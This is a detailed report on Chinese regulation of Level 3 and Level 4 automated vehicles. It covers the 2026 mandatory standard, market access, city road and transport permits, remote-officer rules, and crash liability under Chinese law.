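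Step 6 is easy to overlook. Revised mandatory standards on general vehicle safety (GB 7258-2026) and on vehicle dimensions and weights (GB 1589-2026) take effect on the same day as the automated driving standard. GB 1589-2026 expressly allows for radar, cameras and communications antennas on the outside of a car. A manufacturer preparing for July 2027 therefore has to check the body and hardware, as well as the driving system, against new rules.

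The official time limits are a poor guide to how long approval would take under the 2027 route, because they exclude technical review, which is likely to include the three checks. In the pilot, the first two approvals came 25 months after the programme was announced. The standard should reduce the time spent arguing over what to test, but the first applicants may have to wait while inspectors learn to judge safety cases.

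### Does the standard end the pilot?

Neither MIIT's August announcement nor the September 2026 industry plan ends the access pilot or turns conditional access into ordinary access. The ministry does not say what will happen to the two conditional approvals from 2025.

Gu Jianmin of the parts supplier Valeo told Xiao and Ge that the standard would remove policy barriers to mass production and lawful road use of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. Pony.ai implied the same for Level 4 when it spoke of "large-scale access" in Economic Information Daily. CCTIME is more cautious and expects the next stage to be larger pilots for Level 3 alongside commercial Level 4 services in limited settings. On its view, the pilot would grow before it ended.

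The optimists have a decent legal argument. MIIT could limit the pilot cars to certain expressways because it approved them under the exemption for new technology. A car that meets every ordinary condition, including a mandatory standard written for its driving system, should not need an exemption, so MIIT would lose its usual ground for confining the car to one city.

The exemption would also become harder to use for cars that fail the standard, because it is in a ministerial rule, which ranks below the Standardization Law and its ban on selling non-compliant products. MIIT might argue that a truly new design deserves an exception, but it would need a stronger legal basis than it did when no mandatory standard existed.

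The pilot, however, provides insurance, trained safety officers, a control platform and a city that has agreed to host the cars, none of which the standard covers. If MIIT grants ordinary access before other authorities have replaced those arrangements, private buyers could own Level 3 cars without clear rules for using them. At least at first, MIIT will most likely use the new checks to decide which cars are safe enough and keep some of the pilot's limits on where they may drive.

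### Software updates and recalls

Most of a car's design used to be settled at approval. Manufacturers can now change how a car drives with a software update, so the authorities have had to extend their control to the years after sale.

In February 2025, MIIT and SAMR issued a notice on market access, recalls and over-the-air updates. According to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, it targets connected vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance and those with over-the-air update functions. Manufacturers must test and report on safety features and submit details of their updates, according to Digital Policy Alert.

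The notice also affected cars already on the market. Just Auto reported that companies with approved connected vehicles had until 1 June 2025 to supply additional technical data. Their earlier approval did not exempt them from new duties, and companies that gain Level 3 access before July 2027 should expect the same.

How an update to the imaginary saloon would be handled depends on what it changes. A new colour for the icon that shows the system is active would probably need only a report, as long as the signal still met the standard. Raising the top speed from 80 to 100 km/h would change the design operating conditions, so the maker would have to settle with MIIT whether the car was still the approved type before sending out the new software, because MIIT's 2021 opinions bar unapproved changes to automated driving functions.

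If the update fixed a dangerous fault, such as late braking behind stationary lorries, it would count as a recall. Just Auto confirms that some updates addressing safety defects come under the recall procedures, even though no owner has to visit a garage. A recall puts the defect on the public record and brings in SAMR. If the fix were included in the monthly update without a recall, owners might not learn about the risk they had been running.

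In August 2025, SAMR and MIIT published a further draft notice on recalls and production conformity for connected new-energy vehicles, with comments due by 15 September. Production conformity means that each car leaving the factory matches the type that MIIT approved. According to the headline of IT Home's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other departments* (2025), an advertising rule would bar companies from implying to consumers that assisted driving is autonomous driving.

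### The enforcement action of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, MIIT, MPS, SAMR and the environment ministry jointly began a one-year national campaign on the quality and production conformity of road vehicles. The campaign covers the whole vehicle industry, but *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists several targets that directly concern automated driving.

Inspectors are to check whether companies have adequately tested their driver-assistance and automated-driving functions, and whether they protect vehicles and cloud platforms against cyberattacks and AI failures. They are also to check whether designers considered foreseeable misuse, whether advertising matches what the car can do, and whether companies keep complete logs for investigators.

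Most of the campaign falls before 1 July 2027. Until then, inspectors cannot treat a breach of GB 44721-2026 as a violation and must rely on rules already in force, including each product's own approval conditions. The agencies will still learn from the campaign how carmakers test their systems in practice. A company that cannot produce its logs in March 2027 is unlikely to have a convincing safety case ready by July.

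Checking logs and advertising can also reveal problems that the three checks before approval might miss. For example, an inspector can confirm in a test centre that a car gives clear takeover warnings, but can find out only after the car is on sale whether salespeople tell buyers that they can ignore those warnings.

### Rules on validation and safety events still to come

The same four agencies published a draft notice on 10 October 2026 that would strengthen the safety assessment of innovative vehicle designs and the testing of vehicles during development. The draft expressly includes the validation of software functions and applies to vehicles with automated driving. The consultation closed on 10 November, and the notice remains a draft.

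The notice covers more than GB 44721-2026 because it applies to innovative products that affect safety in general. A car with an unusual steering control and a Level 3 system might therefore need an assessment of the control under the notice and a safety case for the driving system under the standard. The final notice would be more useful if it let a company submit one set of evidence for both, particularly evidence on how a driver takes back control.

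A common way to report dangerous events is also missing. MIIT said in August that it would keep developing supporting standards for automated driving, including one for exchanging and managing data about safety events. Its announcement gives no date for that standard. SESEC also expects supporting rules on data logging and incident management.

A private owner has no control platform like the ones that pilot operators use, so the manufacturer would have to collect the information for ordinary Level 3 cars. The new standard would need to specify which events to include. If it covered only crashes, the authorities would not find out about a hundred cars that braked for no reason on the same bridge without being hit from behind. But the useful reports might be hard to find among thousands of harmless ones if every instance of hard braking were included.

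A shared definition would also let regulators compare companies. Manufacturers that monitor their cars closely will tend to find more problems, so a raw count of reports could make careful companies look more dangerous.

### Access reforms in the five-year plan

The industry plan of 10 September 2026 includes changes to the approval system itself. It calls for better access requirements for automated driving systems, testing that integrates simulation with real vehicles, and mechanisms for assessing the technology's maturity and safety. A maturity assessment could help MIIT decide when a type of system no longer needs pilot conditions, though the summary of the plan in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* does not mention that purpose.

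The plan also calls for revised laws and regulations on vehicle production access, road traffic, transport, surveying and insurance. MIIT can rewrite its own access rules, but changes to national law have to go through the legislature. The legislature is now considering a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that would add another condition for market access, requiring a qualified testing institution to confirm that an automated vehicle obeys traffic rules. A draft mandatory standard from MPS appears intended to supply the methods for that test and would take effect twelve months after publication. A manufacturer that passes MIIT's three checks in 2027 may therefore face a fourth within a few years.

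## What permissions does an approved vehicle still need?

MIIT's approval allows a manufacturer to sell a vehicle type, but buyers need further permissions to use the vehicles. Article 5 of Shenzhen's regulations, *深圳经济特区智能网联汽车管理条例* (amended 2026), sets out the sequence. A vehicle may go on sale once it is in the national or the city's product catalogue and has market access. GB 44721-2026 directly affects only this step. The vehicle may use the roads once the traffic police have registered it, and it may carry passengers or goods for money once the transport authorities have licensed the business.

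The later permissions cover questions that testing one car cannot answer, such as whether the owner can pay for an injury, which streets are suitable, and who will come if the car breaks down with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Plates, insurance and a data connection

Shenzhen's measures for registering Level 3 and Level 4 cars took effect on 1 March 2026 and run for three years. Before registration, the manufacturer or seller must connect the car to a government supervision platform and make sure it uploads safety data, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The usual vehicle quota also applies.

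The car must save at least 90 seconds of data from before any crash or fault, including video from inside and outside, and keep it for at least 30 days. Xiamen's draft testing rules set the same 90-second minimum but require the data to be kept for a year. In the national access pilot, the operator also shares data on safety events with a system run by the Ministry of Public Security.

Shenzhen requires the ordinary compulsory motor insurance and third-party liability insurance, plus cover for the occupants if the car carries people. Its regulations set no minimum sum. The minimum is five million yuan per vehicle in the access pilot and in Xiamen's draft, and ten million for motorway testing in Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen.

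Even if a Level 3 car in Shenzhen has plates and insurance and fully meets GB 44721-2026, Article 35 requires the driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and its surroundings while the system drives, and be ready to take over at any time. The driver's duty is much the same as that of a safety officer in the access pilot.

### Permission for particular roads

An automated driving system may be used only where the authorities allow it, even if its design operating conditions cover other places. The two Level 3 models approved in 2025 are limited to specified expressways. Shenzhen's industry bureau can likewise restrict where people use a vehicle it has admitted, or for what purpose.

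Shenzhen's rules for driverless cars changed on 1 July 2026. Article 34 now allows most Level 4 vehicles to run without a driver, although they must normally keep manual controls. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) treats the Level 4 change as the main one. City-wide operation is possible but not guaranteed, because Article 34 also confines cars without a driver to areas and roads that the traffic police have marked out, and Article 17 lets the city open either selected districts or its whole territory in an orderly way.

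Companies testing in Shenzhen must also start on simpler roads before moving to more complex ones. In its 2025 note on the draft testing rules, *《深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）》的编制说明*, the city's transport bureau proposed four grades of road by complexity, with applicants starting at the lowest. The draft also limited a company's first application for driverless testing to 10 passenger-carrying vehicles or 20 goods vehicles. The final rules, in force since 1 June 2026, keep the graded opening of roads.

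A draft from Shenzhen's Longhua district, *深圳市龙华区智能网联汽车商业化运营试点管理办法（试行）（征求意见稿）*, would also have a district working group run paid pilots. The group would consist of the district's industry bureau, local transport and police branches, and subdistrict offices. A company that wanted to charge fares in several districts might have to deal with several such groups.

### Licences to carry paying passengers

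The Ministry of Transport's trial guidelines of December 2023 cover automated buses, taxis, coaches and lorries. Operators need the normal licences for their line of business and may not carry dangerous goods. Level 3 and Level 4 taxis must have a safety officer on board. A "fully automated" taxi may use a remote officer instead, but only in a designated area and with the city government's consent. Each remote officer may oversee at most three vehicles.

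Read literally, the guidelines leave out the robotaxis now in service, which are Level 4, because they allow remote supervision only for Level 5. Cities have since written rules for Level 4 vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat. They could do this because the guidelines are administrative guidance, which ranks below local legislation such as Shenzhen's. The ministry's October 2026 guide to digital transport services includes the supervision of automated passenger transport among its 23 scenarios, but it doesn't license anyone either.

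In Shenzhen, the company needs a road transport business licence and each vehicle needs a transport certificate. The city's transport bureau writes the entry conditions for automated services.

Shanghai separates trial services from ordinary commercial ones. Its 2021 rules, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法*, recognise four stages: road testing, demonstration application, demonstration operation and commercial operation. Under the 2022 rules for demonstration operation, *上海市智能网联汽车示范运营实施细则*, the transport commission confirms the company's safety declaration and issues a notice.

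Shanghai's trial services are still small. In 2025, 13 companies had demonstration-operation licences for 192 vehicles and completed about 556,000 passenger orders, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026). That is roughly 2,900 orders per vehicle. Across all licence types, the city had 932 vehicles from 41 companies.

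For the commercial stage, Shanghai's measures of 27 October 2026 require every vehicle to be listed in MIIT's product catalogue and properly registered. The operator must then obtain the relevant transport licences. A robotaxi on a temporary test plate therefore cannot qualify just by driving enough kilometres, because its model first needs market access. The consultation draft, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）（征求意见稿）*, would also have accepted "equivalent" product recognition, which might have allowed vehicles outside the national catalogue. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* mentions only the catalogue in its account of the final text.

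Shanghai also adopted a taxi ordinance on 20 November 2026, which reportedly takes effect on 20 December. An October draft included a commitment to promote automated driving in taxi services but kept the ordinary operating permits. Unless the final wording differs greatly from the draft, the ordinance will not replace the permissions described above.

### Remote officers and stranded cars

On the night of 31 March 2026, dozens of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at the same time on main and elevated roads in Wuhan. The Korean newspaper ETNews reported that some passengers were stuck inside for a long time, emergency call functions failed in some cars, and there were rear-end collisions (*우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, 2026). The police attributed the stoppage to a system fault.

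The authorities then suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the authorisations were in force again by 23 July and puts the number of vehicles at about a hundred.

Vehicle approval is poorly suited to preventing this kind of failure. A car that stops in its lane when it cannot continue may have done the best thing available, but a hundred cars doing so together can block roads that rescue crews need. An inspector testing a single car would learn little about how a fleet behaves when a service its cars share goes wrong.

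Shanghai's October measures deal with some of these problems for Level 4 cars being tested or demonstrated with no safety officer inside. By default, each car must have its own remote officer, though a company can ask to have one officer cover up to three cars. If a car develops a fault or leaves its design operating conditions, it must immediately carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre while the remote officer helps. If it cannot move again, the company must send staff to the scene within 15 minutes of the failure, compared with two hours in the consultation draft.

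The rule sets a 15-minute limit for dispatching staff to the car, though some accounts suggest that they must reach it within that time. Staff could leave after ten minutes and take another forty to get through traffic blocked by the car.

The ratio of one officer to three cars works well only if the cars need help at different times. If each car needed attention 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more of an officer's three cars would need it together only about 0.7% of the time. In a failure like Wuhan's, all three would need it at once. The staffing limit therefore helps with everyday problems, but a company also needs a plan for a failure of the whole fleet.

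Shanghai's other conditions also apply after a company receives its permit. The company must suspend a vehicle if the data connection fails. After a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag, it must stop the activity concerned, report within 24 hours and submit an analysis within five days. During demonstration operation, the city's joint working group must approve software updates before the company installs them.

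Other places made smaller changes in 2026. Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, also allows one remote officer for three vehicles and requires at least 40 hours of professional training. Jining, in Shandong, tightened its rules in October by deleting a clause on the possible testing of some driverless delivery and cleaning vehicles without ordinary plates. Companies can no longer cite that clause in an application, though the deletion does not ban such vehicles.

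### Shenzhen, Beijing and Shanghai compared

Beijing's regulations on autonomous vehicles have been in force since 1 April 2025. Like Shenzhen's, they are local legislation, and they cover infrastructure, road use, safety and legal liability. The city added detailed measures for testing and demonstration on 24 October 2025. These apply to Levels 3 to 5 and require companies to operate with a safety officer before they try driverless operation.

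| | Shenzhen | Beijing | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Regulations of 2022, amended from July 2026 | Regulations in force since April 2025 | Municipal rules of 2022; detailed measures of October 2026 |
| Product catalogue | National or the city's own | National in the access pilot | National for commercial services |
| Cars without a driver | Only in areas set by the police | Only after a stage with a safety officer | One remote officer per car, or one for up to three with approval |
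| Results from other cities | Accepted as evidence | Recognised under the testing measures | Draft allowed simpler procedures |

Shenzhen has gone furthest in writing permanent rules for ordinary ownership, including registration. A vehicle in the city's catalogue can qualify for local plates even if it is not in the national catalogue. From July 2027, the national ban on selling noncompliant vehicles will probably limit this option, unless Shenzhen has clear authority as a special economic zone to depart from the ban.

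Beijing and Shanghai rely more on stages that a company must complete in order. This suits robotaxi operators, which can begin with a few cars and add more, but it is less useful to private buyers, who want to know at purchase where the system may drive.

### A separate test of obedience to traffic rules

Work on the draft MPS standard for testing whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules began on 27 January 2026 with an 18-month schedule, and public consultation opened on 3 September. The standard would take effect twelve months after publication, which would be about July 2028 if the drafters use the full 18 months.

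The police test would be narrower than MIIT's three checks because it would assess only whether the car obeys traffic rules, not its overall safety.

A car can obey traffic rules without driving carefully, and vice versa. If it passes a row of parked vans at exactly the speed limit, it may break no specific rule, though a careful driver would slow down in case a child stepped out. If it drives along an empty bus lane during restricted hours, it may endanger nobody but still break the rules.

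The two sets of tests will also overlap. A car already fails the current national track tests if it crosses a solid line. In the access pilot, technical bodies attached to the traffic police assessed the parts of a manufacturer's test plan and results that concerned safe operation, so the ministries have divided this work before. Shanghai's draft also included a traffic-rules test, which covered whether a vehicle used its lights correctly and detected priority vehicles or traffic police.

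A single set of track tests could supply evidence for both ministries if they agreed on the scenarios and measurements. Otherwise, a manufacturer might have to repeat the same test, such as stopping at a red light, for two testing bodies. Under the draft Road Traffic Safety Law, the police test would come before sale rather than at registration.

Local rules will also be hard to cover in a national test. Bus-lane hours, lorry bans and temporary restrictions differ between cities and change often. Testers can check that a car reads signs and follows an updated map, but somebody still has to keep the map correct in each city.

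### Does a national standard reduce repeated testing?

Cities had begun to accept one another's evidence before the mandatory standard existed. Under Article 13 of Shenzhen's regulations, a company that has tested a vehicle elsewhere can submit its original application and the test materials when it applies to carry out the same activity in Shenzhen. The 2026 amendment did not change this clause. Beijing's 2025 measures also provide for recognition between jurisdictions.

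Under these "mutual recognition" arrangements, Shenzhen accepts another city's evidence, but the company still needs permission from Shenzhen. It must make a safety declaration for Shenzhen, have the authorities confirm it and obtain a Shenzhen test plate.

Competition between cities seems to have done more than national standardisation to encourage recognition of test results from elsewhere. In its note, Shenzhen's transport bureau cited progress in driverless testing in Beijing, Guangzhou and Wuhan, and said that accepting outside results would attract companies to Shenzhen. It also proposed testing only 2% of a company's first batch of vehicles, with a 1,000-kilometre driving test, and exempting vehicles of the same model, system and architecture from repeat tests.

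Xiamen's 2026 draft would require random tests of at least 10% of the vehicles, which is ten cars in a fleet of 100, compared with two in Shenzhen. The draft has no clause on recognising other cities' results, although it lets provincial or higher-level test centres carry out the function tests. Before a demonstration, the vehicles would also have to complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated driving on the roads the company intends to use.

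Even districts within one city may require their own testing. Shenzhen's draft testing rules, *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, support districts recognising each other's results. Yet Pingshan District generally requires 15,000 kilometres of testing within its borders before a company's first driverless activity there, a distance that up to five matching cars may share. The company then needs 8,000 kilometres of driverless testing, followed by 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of driverless demonstration for each car it will charge fares for.

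If five cars could also share the 8,000 kilometres, each would drive a total of 5,600 kilometres. Judging by their total distance and hours, test vehicles in Shanghai averaged about 18 km/h in 2025. At that speed, each car would need about 300 hours to meet Pingshan's requirements, or a month of ten-hour days. A serious company can afford the driving, but it may well spend more on preparing an application for each stage and waiting for the reviews.

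Businesses have complained about this paperwork. At Shanghai's annual political session in February 2026, Sun Yin, chairman of the Eastern Hongqiao Group, asked for one-stop approval and oversight so that companies "don't have to jump through multiple hoops", according to *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* (Lu, 2026).

GB 44721-2026 should do most to reduce the need for local tests of basic abilities, such as responding to traffic lights, pedestrians and cars that cut in. Once an independent body has run these tests using a national method, a city has little reason to repeat them on a track. Shanghai's draft already allowed simpler procedures and fewer tests for vehicles admitted through the national access pilot, and it would be natural to extend this to every vehicle type that meets the standard.

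But the standard does not require cities to do so. It sets a minimum for the vehicle, and a city that controls access to its roads can still ask for more.

Some local testing is worth keeping. A car that drives well on Shanghai's flat, regular streets may not handle Chongqing's steep, winding ones. Mobile coverage also varies from street to street, and a robotaxi may need a signal to get remote help. Under Shanghai's draft, companies check the signal with network operators before they test connected functions. Cities could sensibly accept the national results on what the car can do and limit their own tests to local roads, communications and rescue arrangements.

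## Who is liable for a crash, and does meeting the standard matter?

GB 44721-2026 sets technical requirements for vehicles and their manufacturers but does not determine who pays for a crash. Liability comes from national laws, mainly the Road Traffic Safety Law, the Civil Code and the Product Quality Law. None of these has special rules for automated vehicles, though the legislature is considering a draft.

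The standard can still affect a lawsuit, because the Product Quality Law defines a defective product partly by whether it meets national safety standards. Whether a car met GB 44721-2026 is therefore relevant to a claim against its manufacturer, but much less so to a claim against its driver.

沈 (2024), in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）*, divides crashes of conventional cars under Chinese law into those with no defect in the car, those caused by a defect, and those caused by both a defect and a careless driver. A Level 3 crash can fall into any of these groups, but it is harder to tell which because nobody has to watch the road for much of the trip.

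### Claims against the driver or owner

After a crash, the traffic police investigate and assign responsibility to the parties. Courts usually start from the police finding but can depart from it.

Under Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, compulsory insurance pays first, but a serious injury can cost far more than it covers. Since September 2020 it has paid at most 200,000 yuan for a crash in which the insured vehicle bears responsibility: 180,000 for death or disability, 18,000 for medical treatment and 2,000 for property damage.

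The rest depends on who the car hit. Between two motor vehicles, the party at fault pays, and if both were at fault, they share the loss in proportion. Pedestrians, cyclists and riders of electric bicycles that count as non-motor vehicles have stronger protection. The motor vehicle's side pays in full if the victim did nothing wrong and less if the victim was partly to blame. Even if the vehicle's side was blameless, it may have to pay up to 10%.

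Under the Civil Code, the person using the car is normally liable for a crash. An owner who lent the car out is liable only for their own fault, such as lending it to someone unfit to drive. A court might also find an owner at fault for lending a Level 3 car to a friend without explaining takeover requests, but no specific rule covers this.

The fault rule for crashes between two motor vehicles does not suit Level 3 well. A driver who hits the back of a van while reading a message is plainly at fault in an ordinary car, but at Level 3 the system may have allowed the driver to read. The law has no concept of a car's own fault, so a court can either treat the car's bad driving as the fault of the vehicle's side as a whole or look for a mistake by a particular person. The two approaches can give different results.

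### Claims against the manufacturer or seller

Articles 1202 and 1203 of the Civil Code make the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product and let the injured person claim from either the manufacturer or the seller. If the one that pays was not responsible for the defect, it can recover the money from the other. A carmaker that bought its driving system from a software company is still the manufacturer of the car and has to settle with its supplier separately.

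A manufacturer cannot escape liability for a defective self-driving car by showing that it was careful. Sun Haoliang, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* (2026) that self-driving cars come under product liability because they directly affect people's physical safety and property. Generative AI mostly produces information, so claims about it generally depend on fault. Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), makes fault the default rule for AI cases unless the law provides otherwise, as it does for defective products.

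The injured person normally has to prove that the car had a defect, that harm occurred and that the defect caused the harm. This is difficult without access to the software. The Consumer Protection Law helps car buyers a little, because the business has to disprove a fault that the buyer discovers within six months of delivery. The driver of another vehicle cannot rely on that rule because they did not buy the car.

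The Product Quality Law also limits claims for a defect to ten years after delivery to the first consumer, unless the product has a longer stated period of safe use. Some Level 3 cars will probably still be on the road then, running software much newer than the cars themselves.

A manufacturer that knowingly sells a defective car may have to pay punitive damages if the defect kills someone or seriously harms their health. The same applies if it fails to take effective action, such as a recall, after discovering a defect in cars already sold.

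### When breaking the standard makes a car defective

Under Article 46 of the Product Quality Law, a product is defective if it poses an unreasonable danger to people or to other people's property. Where national or industry standards exist to protect health and safety, a defect means failure to meet those standards.

The part about standards makes it easier for an injured person to prove a defect. If a Level 3 system takes 50 seconds to judge whether its driver can take over, and the limit is 30, the injured person only has to prove that the car exceeded the limit. They don't have to argue about how long a reasonable system would take.

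The change from a recommended to a mandatory standard matters most for liability under Article 46. The article refers to national standards without saying that they must be mandatory. But its definition dates from 1993, when the Standardization Law then in force made health and safety standards mandatory, so its drafters probably had mandatory standards in mind. A manufacturer that departs from the recommended standard, GB/T 44721-2024, can argue that it was free to do so, but it will not be able to argue this under the mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026.

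The mandatory standard can therefore make claims easier to prove without any change to liability law. This fits Chen and Liu's point that a standard gets its force from the laws behind it. In a lawsuit over a defective car, the relevant law is Article 46, while separate rules cover administrative penalties.

An injured person has to show that the manufacturer's breach of the standard caused the harm, so a breach doesn't make the manufacturer liable for every crash. If the only breach is a missing explanation in the online manual, for example, it cannot have caused a failure to brake.

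A car sold in March 2027 cannot breach a standard that takes effect that July, and manufacturers of already approved types may have until July 2028 to comply. A claimant could still use the published text as evidence of what engineers considered necessary for safety when the car was sold.

### Whether meeting the standard is a defence

Chinese courts and scholars disagree about whether a product that meets the standard can still be defective.

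On a narrow reading of Article 46, an applicable standard replaces the general test of unreasonable danger, so a product that meets the standard has no defect. This reading follows the article's wording closely, and some courts have rejected claims on this basis. It also gives manufacturers certainty. A company may reasonably feel unfairly treated if a court finds its car defective after the state approved it under a national standard.

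Most Chinese tort scholars favour a broad reading, under which a product can meet the standard and still be unreasonably dangerous. For example, a car that passes the current track tests, which leave out wet roads, may be unable to stop in the rain. Under the narrow reading, anyone it hits as a result would bear the loss.

The rules on recalls support the broad reading. The State Council's 2012 regulations on defective vehicles define a defect as either a failure to meet safety standards or another unreasonable danger. It would be strange if SAMR could order a car recalled as defective while a court held that the same car had no defect because it met the standard.

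The Supreme People's Court's opinion also seems closer to the broad reading. According to Sun Haoliang, a judge deciding whether an AI product is defective should consider its nature and use, its ability to learn and how much control the user has. A judge would have little reason to weigh these factors if a test certificate settled the matter. But Sun does not directly discuss compliance with mandatory standards, so this is only indirect support.

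The criminal-law scholar Pi Yong similarly argues in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* that meeting safety standards for algorithms makes production lawful but does not fully resolve how a car should act in an emergency. Pi's argument concerns criminal responsibility, so it applies to compensation only by analogy.

Compliance with GB 44721-2026 is a weaker defence than compliance would be for a simple product, because the standard measures a system against a competent and attentive driver. If the system hits a van that such a driver would easily have avoided, the injured person can argue that it failed the standard even though it passed every test, which removes much of the difference between the two readings.

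Market access approval is also evidence about a vehicle type at the time it was approved. The car in the crash may have a badly fitted camera or newer software. To use compliance as a defence, the manufacturer should have to show that this particular car met the standard, which is harder than producing the approval for its type.

Courts will most likely treat approval as strong evidence for the manufacturer but allow the injured person to challenge it. That would fit the standard better than an automatic defence, since many of its requirements depend on inspectors' judgement.

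### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under Article 41 of the Product Quality Law, the manufacturer of a defective car is not liable if it can prove that it never put the car into circulation, that the defect did not exist when the car entered circulation, or that scientific and technical knowledge at that time could not have revealed the defect.

The last of these may become important for automated driving, because no manufacturer can test every situation a car might meet. But it depends on what science could have discovered, so a manufacturer that skipped a well-known test cannot use its own ignorance as a defence.

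Whether a defect could have been found depends largely on how the court describes it. Suppose low sun on a freshly painted road confuses a car's cameras. The court could call the defect a failure to handle that exact combination of light and paint, which perhaps no test would have found, or a failure to handle glare, a problem engineers have known about for decades. The injured person will prefer the general description and the manufacturer the specific one.

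If a car that went on sale in 2027 causes a crash in 2030 while running software installed that year, the court has to decide which year's knowledge counts. Article 41 refers to when the manufacturer put the product into circulation, which suits a car that stays the same after sale. A claimant could argue that each major software update puts a new product into circulation, but the law does not yet settle this point.

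A manufacturer that succeeds with this defence after one crash is unlikely to keep succeeding with it as crashes accumulate. Article 1206 of the Civil Code requires it to act promptly on defects it discovers after sale, for example by warning owners or recalling cars. If it acts too slowly or does too little, it is liable for the additional harm.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

The opinion of 7 September 2026 has 24 articles, and Article 11 covers crashes involving automated vehicles and vehicles with driver assistance. The opinion is guidance on applying existing law, so courts must still base their judgments on the statutes.

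*读懂最高法新规* (2026), by An Ranran of the business news outlet Yicai, sets out the main rules and a commentary by Zhou Jiahai, head of the research office at the Supreme People's Court, and colleagues. Until the legislature makes special rules, the ordinary law on traffic crashes and defective products applies. According to the commentary, a court first divides responsibility among the parties to the crash, then decides who on each party's side should finally pay, depending on the cause.

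If a Level 3 car hits a van, the court first divides responsibility between the two vehicles. It then considers whether the Level 3 car's driver or manufacturer should bear that car's share. This ought to help the van driver, who would otherwise have to deal with the whole software dispute at the start. But the commentary doesn't explain how the fault rule applies when the person in the Level 3 car did nothing wrong.

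The opinion is more specific about driver assistance. If a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver together cause harm, the injured person can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller in one case. The opinion cites Article 1172 of the Civil Code. Under that article, each party pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if a court cannot determine the shares, as the legal scholar Shen Weixing explained in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026).

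When an injured person claims against both the driver and the manufacturer, each owes only its own share under Article 1172. Suppose the loss is 500,000 yuan after insurance, and a court finds the driver 60% responsible and the manufacturer 40%. If the driver has no money, the manufacturer still owes only 200,000 yuan. The court's commentary rightly stresses that suing the manufacturer is useful when the driver cannot pay and insurance falls short, but the injured person may still not recover the full loss.

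Earlier cases focused on drivers. In February 2026 China's top court published five guiding criminal cases, and Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reported that drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after switching on driver assistance. In one case, a drunk man surnamed Wang used an illegal device to defeat the car's monitoring and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. He received a month and a half of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. These cases concern driver assistance and do not settle what a Level 3 driver may do.

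Under the new opinion, the driver's duty does not automatically free the manufacturer from liability in a civil case. Liu Xi of National Business Daily, in *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026), connects this to crashes where driver assistance switches off about a second before impact. The manufacturer can still point out that a Level 2 driver was supposed to be watching. But the injured person can argue that a late switch-off, with no useful warning, was itself a defect.

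The court did not write a matching rule on shared liability for automated driving. Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told An that liability for a crash is closely tied to driving, and in automated driving the system drives. Zhang did not rule out liability for people in the car, who might have a duty to supervise it. Zhang also noted that hardly any automated vehicles were on the road outside tests and demonstrations, so there was little to base rules on.

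This reasoning is easier to apply to an empty robotaxi than to a Level 3 car, where a person has to respond to a takeover request. If that person ignores the request and the system also fails, both may have contributed to the crash. Article 1172 is a general rule, so a court could apply it without a special provision for Level 3.

### Misleading claims and access to data

Manufacturers and sellers can also be liable for false or misleading claims about a car's level of automation, intelligence, performance or use, according to 央视新闻's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026). The buyer of a Level 2 car advertised as self-driving could sue on this basis. If the court finds fraud, the Consumer Protection Law allows additional damages of three times the price, or 600,000 yuan for a 200,000-yuan car, which could cost a manufacturer more than many ordinary crashes.

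The opinion also lets courts order manufacturers, sellers, operators and others who control the data to provide true and complete event records, to the extent needed to find the cause of a crash. Under the general rules on civil evidence, if a company refuses without good reason, the court can accept the other side's account of what the records would have shown.

Ji Xuehong, the automotive researcher quoted earlier, told National Business Daily that the party with more information should bear more of the burden of proof. A manufacturer could then use its data to show that a driver ignored a takeover request, but would be at a disadvantage if it could not explain what its system did. This goes further than the opinion, which gives the injured person access to data but does not generally reverse the burden of proof.

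In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026), Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, criticises the opinion for leaving unclear how courts should judge fault in AI cases, and expects more detailed rules for fields such as automated driving. The criticism matters more for claims against drivers than against manufacturers, because manufacturers' product liability does not depend on fault.

### What the recorder and the safety case can show

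GB 44497-2024, the mandatory standard for automated-driving recorders, has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* distinguishes this recorder from the event data recorder under GB 39732-2020, which mainly captures the crash itself. An event data recorder might show how hard a car braked, while an automated-driving recorder also stores data on the driving system's operation, which can show whether the system or a person was driving.

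The access pilot's guide, issued nine months before GB 44497-2024, has a detailed list of its own. It is not the standard's list, but it is a good indication of the records that are useful after a crash:

| Kind of record | Contents in the pilot guide |
|---|---|
| Events | System switched on or off; request to intervene; start of a minimal risk manoeuvre; severe failure; risk of collision; collision |
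| Vehicle | Identity, recorder details, condition and movement |
| Driving system | Information on how it was operating |
| Surroundings | Information on the driving environment |
| People | What the driver and occupants did, and their condition |

The pilot guide also requires protection against tampering, storage that survives a power cut and a standard way to extract the data. Without these protections, a manufacturer and an injured person could dispute whether the records in a liability case were genuine.

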